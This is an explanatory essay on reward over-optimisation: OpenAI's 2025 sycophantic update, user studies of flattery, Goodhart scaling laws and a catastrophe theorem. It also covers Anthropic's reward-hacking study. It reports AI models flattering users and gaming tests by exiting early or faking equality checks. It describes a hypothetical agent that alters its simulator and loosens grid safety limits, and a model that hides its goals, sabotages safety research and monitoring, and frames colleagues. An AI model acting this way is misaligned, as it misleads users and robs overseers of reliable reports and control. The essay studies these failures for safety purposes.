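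The company also ran A/B tests, which give a new version to a small group of users and compare the results with another version's. Several candidates reached this stage. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that one, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

The remaining check was what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to the model and judge whether it behaves well. Some of them thought HH felt slightly off. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during this testing, and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. But three employees told the journalists that the team responsible for ChatGPT's manner set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy specifically. If they are right, the company had a more precise warning than its account suggests.

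OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few expert testers, and that it released the update because the users who tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers had no measurements to weigh against the A/B results because the company's release process did not yet include a test for sycophancy. Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle and had not planned to announce it.

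The A/B test largely repeated the training signal, so it provided little independent confirmation. Training had rewarded answers that users liked, and the test then measured whether users liked the answers. If what users liked differed from what benefited them, both measures would be wrong in the same direction.

Meta caught a different failure because its live test measured something other than the training score. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 successive versions of a chatbot for social conversation, which the company trained to increase engagement. For the twelfth version, the reward model preferred the new answers to the old ones 70.7% of the time on prompts from users, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. But on internal prompts the figure was only 43.7%, and in a live test the amount of use per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers concluded that they had over-optimised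 the reward model, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. However, the live test protected only engagement, so if engagement itself had been bad for users, the results would have looked as reassuring as OpenAI's did.

### What flattering models do to the people who use them

The most direct evidence of harm comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which tested 11 leading models on a large set of personal questions. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The set included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases.

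The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, those who got the flattering chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. Yet participants across the experiments rated the flattering answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, and those in the live conversations were 13% more inclined to use the flattering chatbot again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would reward flattery, even though it made people less willing to repair their relationships.

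The size of the harm is harder to judge because the flattering chatbot was compared with one that disapproved, and the disapproval may account for some of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral chatbot as its main comparison. In a supplementary experiment with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less.

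Their main study followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who used a chatbot had 12 conversations each, on topics the researchers had chosen because flattery was especially likely to matter in them. People with the flattering chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as they were to ask friends and family. They also reported being slightly less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. Both effects were small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers found no difference in time spent with other people or in intellectual humility.

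Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, report the strongest evidence against alarm. They gave 1,500 people decisions drawn from 30 kinds of task, such as investing money or forecasting the stock market. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided without one. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, as it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, and made answers more accurate in tasks with a correct solution. Of 249 researchers surveyed for the study, 82.3% had predicted that it would push people further apart. Apparently the benefit of the chatbot's information outweighed the harm of its flattery. A deliberately more sycophantic version lost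 much of this benefit, but didn't leave people further apart than if they had used no chatbot.

Findings also differ on how much flattery people want. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% chose the flattering one, mostly because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users considered their extra-sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Perhaps people like flattery up to a point and dislike it beyond that. This would limit how far ratings could push a model, and would help explain the public reaction to HH, though not why OpenAI's test users preferred it. The limit would offer little protection if the amount of flattery people enjoy is already enough to mislead them.

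These averages are little help in judging the rare severe cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how many of the crises would have happened anyway. An experiment with a few thousand volunteers would probably miss an effect that struck one user in 100,000, which would be 5,000 people among 500 million users.

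### How much OpenAI corrected

The version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also too flattering. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had said publicly that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept the late March version because it didn't want to lose its improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The company removed the sudden increase in flattery within days, but the slower increase before it remained for months. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking.

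OpenAI also changed how it approves new versions. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality as grounds for blocking a release, even when the A/B results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes address the main weakness of the April process, which was that testers' judgement counted for too little against the A/B results.

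Changing the training signal is harder. OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. But that also has to be measured, and one obvious measure is whether people keep coming back. HH had already done well on daily return. A company that replaced thumbs-up ratings with return visits might train its model to make users dependent on it. Christiano had a similar fear, that each repaired proxy would need another repair.

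Commercial pressure continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

### Why people could correct it, and when they might not

The case fits the early part of Christiano's story well. Approval was a useful proxy until OpenAI relied on it too heavily, and the official figures then made a worse product look better. The case doesn't fit the later part, in which people can't find the fault or can't act on it. The model did nothing to prevent its removal, and OpenAI's staff identified a plausible cause within about a week.

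The fault was easy to see. Anyone can tell that praise for a soggy cereal cafe is silly, and users posted such examples publicly, so others could compare them with their own. A thumbs-up records one person's reaction to one answer, so it can't show that the chatbot is telling everyone they are a genius. The change was also abrupt, and users could remember how ChatGPT had behaved the week before, whereas the increase in flattery in March caused much less of an outcry.

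Subtler errors would weaken this protection. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic. Far fewer of them ended up with firm false beliefs than users without this knowledge, but some still did. Users quickly became sceptical of a very sycophantic chatbot, so a less sycophantic version was harder to resist. Real users may do worse, since participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues often described flattering chatbots as objective or fair.

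People also judge answers less well in subjects they don't know, so their thumbs-up ratings would be less reliable there. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that in a rule-discovery task, a popular chatbot's default answers made people more confident without bringing them closer to the right rule. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) found that when novices were solving problems, a highly sycophantic chatbot corrected fewer of their mistaken beliefs than a less sycophantic one did.

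Suppose a chatbot gave confident but slightly bad advice about pensions. Users could rate the answer that evening but would not learn its true value for thirty years, and even then they might blame the market for their losses. Expert testers, who can notice an odd tone within minutes, would have to study the advice to find the fault. OpenAI might never receive complaints like the ones that alerted it by Sunday.

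OpenAI controlled the model, had kept a working predecessor, and could switch everyone back in about a day. Its ability to do this does not depend on how hard the model's task is. But the ability is useful only while people are willing to use it, and they may become less willing as they come to rely on a system. HH was only days old when OpenAI withdrew it. GPT-4o had been available for over a year when GPT-5 replaced it, and some users said the new model was colder and they felt they had lost a friend. By mid-October, Altman had agreed to let ChatGPT behave more like a friend again.

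## When over-optimising a reward becomes catastrophic: experiments and a 2026 theorem

OpenAI learned that it had given users' approval too much weight only after releasing the resulting model. To find the point at which a proxy stops helping, researchers need the true score throughout training, and people are too slow and expensive to provide it. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of people. Their language models, from the GPT-3 family, are now very old, but later experiments still follow their method.

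### Where a proxy stops helping

Gao and colleagues took a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training) and treated its scores as the true quality of answers. They used this "gold" model to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against a proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers were improving.

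They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, they had the language model write n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, they trained the model itself to give high-scoring answers more often. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing.

They measured how far optimisation had gone by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised model and the starting model. It is zero if each answer is equally likely under both models, and it grows as the optimised model concentrates on answers that the starting model rarely gave. For best-of-n sampling, it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. Choosing the better of two answers gives a divergence of 0.19 nats, the best of 1,000 gives 5.9, and the best of 60,000 gives 10.

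For best-of-n sampling, this curve fitted the results:

R = d(α − βd)

Here R is the gold score gained since the start, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how fast the losses build up. Both depend on the proxy. The gain grows in proportion to d and the loss in proportion to d², so the loss eventually exceeds the gain. The slope of the curve, α − 2βd, falls to zero at d = α/2β, where R peaks at α²/4β. At twice that distance R is back to zero, and any further optimisation leaves the model worse than when it started.

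If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which means choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. The gain disappears at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion, far more than anyone would sample. Reinforcement learning can go further because each step of training begins where the last one ended. Its fitted curve, R = d(α − β log d), falls more gently, and the gain disappears at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak.

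Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, so they were predicting the later results rather than fitting a formula to them. Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, so the larger model did not exploit the proxy much sooner. They compared only those two sizes, so this is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

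Regressional Goodhart cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score, since with ordinary noise a higher proxy score would still mean a higher gold score on average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, then keep rewarding length even when answers are far too long.

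The experiment leaves out the errors human raters make when they prefer an answer that only looks good, because it treats the gold model as right by definition. The flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update was an error of this kind, so a real system can fail even if its reward model predicts the raters perfectly. Gao and colleagues also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

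### What later experiments changed

Some newer training methods learn directly from people's choices, without a separate reward model, and they over-optimise too. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 as the judge and found that Gao's reinforcement-learning curve described the results well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d did about as well as Gao's curve, so the exact formula matters less than the rise and fall it describes.

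Gao and colleagues found no clear rule for how the amount of training data affects the peak, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They argue that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of K or log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the permitted KL divergence and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Beyond a certain point, more optimisation can't help because the comparisons don't contain enough information about what people prefer.

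They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The square root of log M explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score. Plain log M did nearly as well in several tests and slightly better in two, but curves in which the gain was proportional to M or its square root fitted much worse. Adding comparisons therefore improves the peak score very slowly. Increasing them 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises the square root of log M by only about 40%.

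The same rule suggests how far a developer can safely optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log M, so each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as much data, and ten additional nats about 22,000 times as much. Their evidence is limited because a model again supplied the preferences, and they only selected or reweighted existing answers rather than training a language model on the reward.

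### How full optimisation can choose the worst answer

Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a simple example. A model answers a question with A 49% of the time, B 49% and C 2%. The chances that people would find these answers acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model gives 60% of the weight to acceptability and 40% to an irrelevant feature, on which the answers score 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. The rewards are therefore 0.62 for A, 0.48 for B and 0.64 for C, so the least acceptable answer narrowly gets the highest reward.

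Developers often train a model to maximise its reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to λ times the KL divergence. The best solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(reward/λ) and rescales the results so they add up to one. A smaller λ weakens the penalty, so optimisation is stronger. The first and last rows of the table below come from Gans, and the others are calculated from his formula.

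| λ | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C | Average reward | Average acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.594 | 0.824 |
| 0.03 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.620 | 0.861 |
| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.625 | 0.784 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 0.634 | 0.555 |
| Close to 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

Light optimisation mostly replaces B with A, which is a real improvement. Once B is gone, the only way to raise the reward is to replace A with C. Gaining the last 0.02 of average reward lowers acceptability by more than half.

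Testing the reward model beforehand might not have revealed the problem. Across the starting model's answers, the correlation between reward and acceptability is about 0.88, because C is too rare to affect it much. Optimisation then makes C common, so a developer would have to retest the reward model on the optimised model's answers, and keep doing so as training continued.

### When more optimisation is useless, and when it does harm

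Answer C is bad, but people would still accept it 40% of the time. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that whether over-optimisation can do much worse than this depends on the tail of the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on that result and on later work by Majka and El-Mhamdi to compare the tail of the errors with the tail of the true goal.

A tail is heavy if extreme values turn up much more often than in a normal distribution. If the goal has a heavier tail than the proxy's error, an extremely high score usually means an extremely good result, and optimisation keeps helping. As the tail of the error gets heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst cases, the expected result falls without limit. Mathematicians have proved this only for particular families of distributions.

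In a simple example, the true quality of a million candidate answers follows a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each answer's score equals its quality, except that a fault adds 10 points to the scores of 100 answers, regardless of their quality. If a developer keeps the 10,000 answers with the highest scores, only 1% of them are faulty, and their average quality is about 2.6. If the developer keeps only the top 100, practically all of them are faulty, and their average quality is 0. The stricter selection loses the whole gain, but the result is no worse than picking at random.

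Now suppose the 100 answers get their high scores by doing something terrible that the scoring overlooks, so their true quality is −20. The top 10,000 still average about 2.4, but the top 100 average −20. The damage depends on how bad the overlooked outcome is. It might not be very bad for a chatbot answering trivia questions, but it could be for a system that controls machinery.

Maier and colleagues think harmful over-optimisation is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because any proxy leaves out many things people care about, each of which can get worse. They add that nobody can write the true goal as a formula, so nobody can work out in advance where the harm begins. They conclude that developers need a firm limit on optimisation.

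The first claim is a judgement, since nobody has measured the tail of the error for a real general-purpose system. The second is strongest for rare failures, because when quality declines gradually, people can judge samples during training and stop when the answers get worse. In the example, checking 100 of the top 10,000 answers would find one faulty answer on average, and none about 37% of the time.

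### A mathematical definition of catastrophe

These examples concern single answers. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much the designer of a very capable agent acting in the world would have to tell it about human preferences to avoid disaster. They study consequentialist objectives, which score an outcome without regard to how the agent reached it. Such objectives are attractive because, unlike training an agent to imitate people's actions, they would let a designer reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it.

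An outcome here means the whole history of what the agent observes. A true reward, between −1 and 1, represents how much the designer values that outcome. The agent has only a proxy for this reward. It knows how its environment works and chooses a policy, or way of acting, with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing the agent with two baselines. One is the contemporary value, which is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's preferences. They treat this as the value of the world before anyone deploys the AI. For instance, a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.

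The primordial value is the best average true reward when a fully capable agent pursues an objective unrelated to what people want. For example, a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The paper assumes the primordial value is close to zero and the contemporary value is well above it. It sets a safety threshold between the two and defines any performance below that threshold as catastrophic.

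By this definition, an agent causes a catastrophe if it does much worse than an agent that does nothing useful. The definition has no minimum number of deaths, so destroying one firm's records could qualify if the designer cared only about that firm. The theorem applies to society-wide disasters only when the outcomes and the designer's preferences concern whole societies.

Their main illustration does involve a service that many people depend on. An electricity company uses a coding agent to maintain the software that manages its grid. The company rewards the agent for reducing outages and for passing regular tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, which reduces shutdowns. It also alters the simulator so that its software still passes the tests. Both measures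 improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

A clumsy agent would be much safer here, because the company's engineers would probably reject its changes. The company could also forbid this particular trick once someone had thought of it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list and forbid in advance.

### How much information a safe objective needs

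Their first theorem gives a minimum for how much the proxy must reveal about the true reward. If the agent's average performance is to reach the safety threshold, then:

I ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ b)

The quantity I is the mutual information between the true reward and the proxy. Measured in bits, it can't exceed the length of the message in which the designer describes their preferences. V is the safety threshold. The baseline term b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward that an agent gets when it pursues the unrelated objective. The attainability p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. The remaining factor is a KL divergence between two weighted coins, one landing heads with probability V and the other with probability b:

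D(V ‖ b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent of one another, and that what people want is independent of what the environment makes possible.

A simplified case shows why the two factors multiply. Suppose every outcome belongs to one of a million lists, and the environment will allow only the outcomes on one list. A random outcome is safe 1% of the time, and the designer wants the agent's choice to be safe at least half the time. Because the designer doesn't know which list will be allowed, the proxy must steer the agent towards safe outcomes on all of them. Raising the chance of safety from 1% to 50% takes a certain amount of information for each list, so the designer has to supply a million times that amount.

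With p = 10⁻⁶, V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the coin factor is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or about 2.33 bits. Multiplying by a million gives about 2.3 million bits, or under 300 kilobytes, the size of a small image file. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons. That is several times more than Aouad and colleagues used, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect them. The bound is only a minimum, so a proxy that meets it could still be unsafe.

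The bound is therefore forbiddingly large only if safe or attainable outcomes are far rarer than in this example. It is inversely proportional to p, so lowering p to 10⁻¹⁵ would raise it to about 290 terabytes. Changing b has much less effect. Reducing b from 0.01 to one in a million raises the coin factor only from 2.33 bits to about 9.

Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a plan covering every contingency might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the theorem counts roughly the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome, not the bits needed to describe it in full. If one outcome in 100 is safe, that takes fewer than seven bits, however long the full description would be.

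The coin factor alone would reach a terabyte only if b were around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Safe outcomes could conceivably be that rare, since nearly every sequence of log entries a computer could store is meaningless. But much of the missing information would then be about what working logs look like, which an agent could learn by reading real ones. The designer would have to supply only the part that depends on human preferences, and nobody has estimated how large that part is.

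### Whether the theorem's assumptions hold

If rewards are independent across outcomes, learning that people dislike one blackout gives no information about whether they would dislike an almost identical one. Reward models are useful because they generalise between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and offer a second theorem, in which outcomes are grouped so that rewards are identical within a group and independent between groups. The bound keeps its form, but p becomes the chance that the agent could attain at least one outcome in a given group.

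They argue that grouping similar outcomes might not help. If the outcomes in a group are possible in exactly the same environments, the agent can attain either all of them or none. A group is then no easier to attain than a single outcome, so the bound stays as high as before.

The reply depends heavily on that condition. Suppose instead that each outcome has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. A group of 1,000 outcomes would then contain an attainable one about 0.1% of the time, and the minimum in the earlier example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 2,300. A group of 10 million would almost always contain one, so the minimum would be only two or three bits.

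But broad groups bring back the original problem. "The lights stay on" describes a huge number of outcomes, including ones in which the grid runs smoothly because the agent has disabled its safety equipment, and those shouldn't get the same reward as the others. How much generalisation reduces the burden depends on whether people can define groups that are broad enough to be attainable but don't mix disasters with acceptable outcomes. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to later work.

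The theorem also assumes that the designer settles the objective before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues think an agent could do better by learning preferences while people are using it. The designer could correct the agent after watching it act, and the agent could ask about outcomes it was unsure of and learn people's preferences from the environment itself. They have not proved when any of this would prevent a catastrophe.

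A rough calculation by Gao and colleagues supports updating the objective. If a developer splits the same total distance d into k rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh feedback before each one, their curve predicts an additional gain of βd log k. At the distance where a single round would peak, ten rounds would produce more than three times the gain of one. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances simply add up, neither of which they had tested.

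Updating works only if the feedback is sound and arrives in time. Collecting new ratings from users who enjoy flattery would repeat the original mistake. The electricity company might learn that its outage count was a bad measure only after the whole grid failed, when a correction could at best prevent the next blackout. Asking questions would help only if the agent asked about the safety limits before changing them.

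The theorem also assumes an unrealistically capable agent that knows its environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Maier and colleagues point out that real training never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, because the model has limited capacity, the data are finite, and training stops before it finds the best solution. This weakens the case for applying the theorem to present systems, but it doesn't make them safe, because a system that fails to pursue its proxy may pursue something else that nobody intended.

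Developers usually stop training early and then deploy the model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues accept that such a model isn't explicitly optimising an objective while people use it. Some researchers worry that it might still behave as though it were. The paper leaves open when such a model would be safe.

### Stopping at the right amount of optimisation

Limited optimisation of a poor proxy might still be useful even if full optimisation is dangerous. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this that they call Goldilocks' law. The agent starts from the best policies that need no information and incurs a KL penalty for moving away from them. However few bits the designer can supply, there is some proxy and some positive amount of optimisation pressure for which the agent's average result beats the contemporary value. The theorem requires only that some of the starting policies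 sometimes turn out better than others.

Gans's table has the same shape, with acceptability rising from 0.743 to 0.861 before it falls. But Goldilocks' law shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable amount of pressure exist. It doesn't identify either, and the improvement over doing nothing could be tiny.

Developers commonly limit the pressure by penalising KL divergence from the starting model during training, or by stopping training early. In Gao's experiments, the KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as early stopping. Training settled closer to the starting model, but at any given distance from it the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their training settings.

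KL divergence is also a poor safeguard against rare disasters. If the starting model gives a disastrous answer once in a billion times, a limit of one nat would still allow a model that gives it about 6% of the time. Best-of-6 sampling also moves the model by about one nat, but it can make an answer at most six times as likely, so the disastrous answer would appear no more than six times in a billion. How well a KL limit protects against such answers therefore depends on how training uses it. Gao and colleagues likewise warned against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a very small but well-aimed change can greatly alter behaviour.

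To stop early, developers need evidence that the peak has passed. The proxy can't show this, because its score keeps rising after the peak. In Gans's example, a firm that compared two versions of its model by average reward would choose the one scoring 0.640 over the one scoring 0.620, even though people accept only 40% of the first version's answers and 86% of the second's. Meta avoided a similar mistake with its social chatbot because it also measured how much people used each version. For the electricity company, the equivalent would be a simulator that the agent can't alter and engineers who check the safety limits themselves.

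## From gaming a test to wider misconduct: Anthropic's 2025 experiment

In Marklund and colleagues' illustration, a coding agent altered a simulator so that its software would pass. Cheating like this might also change how a model behaves in other situations. Anthropic's November 2025 paper *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* describes a model that learned to cheat on programming tests. Afterwards, the model also lied about its goals and sabotaged safety research, although nobody had trained it to do either.

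Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour leads to bad behaviour in unrelated situations. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley et al., 2026) summarises the original case, in which a model trained to write insecure code began praising Nazis and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers in that case had written the bad behaviour into the training examples, whereas in Anthropic's experiment the cheating arose during reinforcement learning on programming tasks the company had used to develop Claude.

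### How the model learned to cheat

Anthropic gave a pretrained model information about cheating, then rewarded it for passing tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt this procedure at the UK's AI Security Institute and describe two versions of it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one, the instructions for each task explained ways to cheat. In the other, the model first trained on invented news articles, research papers and blog posts that explained them, and the task instructions did not mention them. One way to cheat was to end the program before the tests could run. Another was to return an object that counts as equal to whatever answer the test expects.

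A program that fooled the tests earned the same reward as one that solved the problem, and the model learned to cheat routinely. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's scores on all of Anthropic's tests for misconduct rose sharply when this happened. The model had known about the cheating tricks from the start, so knowledge alone can't explain the rise.

### What it did afterwards

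According to CyberScoop's *New research finds that Claude breaks bad*, Anthropic found that the model pretended to share its developers' aims, sabotaged safety research, interfered with monitoring, cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues and reasoned about harmful goals. In an example from The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, a user asked the model about its goals. The model wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to hack Anthropic's servers, then told the user that it wanted to help people. When researchers asked it to help write code for the study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misconduct.

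The available figures come from secondary sources. Evoke Security (2025), a cybersecurity firm, reports that the model hid its intentions in 50% of responses and sabotaged research code 12% of the time. IBTimes UK's headline puts the rate of hidden intent at 70%, perhaps from a different test, so the true rate is uncertain.

In one scenario, the model worked in customer service and received a hidden message from a group of hackers, who offered to free it from its restrictions if it gave them access to the company's systems. The model refused, but CyberScoop reports that in its reasoning it weighed the lost chance to remove its safety constraints against the risk of a bad grade. A test that recorded only the model's actions would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

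Anthropic then tried ordinary safety training based on human feedback. The Decoder reports that the model afterwards behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when programming.

### Why cheating might spread

One explanation is that the model learns a general strategy of looking for whatever its evaluator rewards. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a trick learned on one task can become a habit that a model carries to others. They cite an earlier experiment in which models that had learned easy forms of gaming were more likely to attempt serious ones, and some went on to tamper with their own reward. The Anthropic researchers also thought their results gave some support to the worry that models that learn to cheat may develop goals related to reward and pursue them elsewhere.

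Another explanation is that models learn from human writing to associate cheating with dishonesty in general. Training that makes a model more likely to cheat may then also make it more likely to act like a dishonest character in other ways.

Suppose, for example, that a model's answers come from an honest character 99% of the time and a dishonest one 1% of the time. The dishonest character cheats on 90% of tasks, and the honest one on 1%. About 48% of all cheating answers come from the dishonest character, so rewarding cheating strongly favours that character. If the instructions forbid cheating and the honest character's rate falls to 0.1%, the dishonest character's share rises to 90%. If the instructions permit cheating and the honest character cheats 80% of the time, the share falls to about 1%. Real training doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows why rewarding the same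 act could affect a model differently under different instructions.

Anthropic's results fit this pattern. The Decoder reports that strict warnings against cheating led to much more misconduct elsewhere, while permission to cheat reduced it dramatically. Researchers call giving such permission "inoculation prompting". The result is hard to explain if cheating spreads only as a general strategy, because a model with permission practises the same tricks and earns the same reward, but both explanations could be partly right.

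### Attempts to repeat the result

The clearest independent confirmation comes from two researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit that had contributed to the original paper. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B, a model whose weights are public, on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. A correct solution would fail these tests, but the model could pass by ending the program early or writing the expected answers directly into its code. As a control, they trained other copies on a version with these loopholes closed.

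The researchers then measured misconduct in two detailed scenarios and in a large set of conversations run by an automated auditor. Misconduct clearly increased in runs where the model learned to cheat, starting at about the time it learned, but not in the other runs. Giving models permission to cheat kept their misconduct scores close to those of models that had never cheated.

Golechha and colleagues had less consistent results. They used four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and all four learned to cheat when the instructions described the tricks. Misconduct rose in some, but hardly at all in the largest. In another version of the experiment, which combined the invented documents with hints in the instructions, the largest model's misconduct score fell.

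Even the models' high scores came mostly from one scenario, in which a model could frame a colleague. One of the most misaligned models averaged 12.8% across six tests. It framed the colleague in 65% of attempts, which accounts for about 10.8 of the 12.8 points. Its rate on each of the other five tests was at most 5.5%. This is weak evidence for a broad change of character, though a model that frames people so often would be dangerous in any workplace.

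They also found no clear benefit from permission. In the two most responsive scenarios, misconduct was highest in runs that used inoculation prompts. But they made only one training run for each wording, on their smallest model, and there was little misconduct to prevent. Jose and Stastny made five runs per condition on a much larger model, so their result deserves more weight on this point.

Anthropic told its model about the tricks, which critics can object to as priming. The hints certainly helped the model find the tricks. But Golechha and colleagues found that models trained on the invented documents still cheated very rarely before reinforcement learning unless the researchers prompted them, so the habit of cheating came mostly from the reward.

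The objection is stronger against the version that used documents. In two of the four models that Golechha and colleagues tested, the documents raised the misconduct score before any reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny saw a similar rise in one of their scenarios. Anthropic had reported no such effect. Documents about cheating may not only describe the tricks but also strengthen the link between cheating and bad character. Nobody has established how much of the later misconduct depends on this.

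### How far the remedies reach

Giving permission works only if developers control the instructions during training. Jose and Stastny tested whether preparing a model beforehand could make later training safe without any special instruction. They wrote about 56,000 documents presenting reward hacking as a helpful way to find weaknesses in tests, and trained the model on them. The model then described reward hacking favourably and defended this view in debates.

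When the model then learned to cheat, its misconduct was worse than that of models without the documents. Its four runs had combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the five runs that had only received hints. Asking the model for its views would have made the remedy look successful. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents changed what the model expressed without breaking the older association between cheating and misconduct, and may even have strengthened that association.

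Giving a model permission to misbehave during training can also leave misconduct that standard tests miss. Dubiński and colleagues studied models trained on examples of bad behaviour, paired with instructions that excused it. These models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the training instructions, even if it meant the opposite. The problem shrank but did not disappear when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning. The experiments trained models to imitate examples instead of using reinforcement learning, so they don't show how much misconduct remains in commercial models.

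Diluting the bad examples did not remove the misalignment either. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 22.3% when they asked it to format its answers as code. Similarly, Anthropic's model behaved well in conversation but not when programming.

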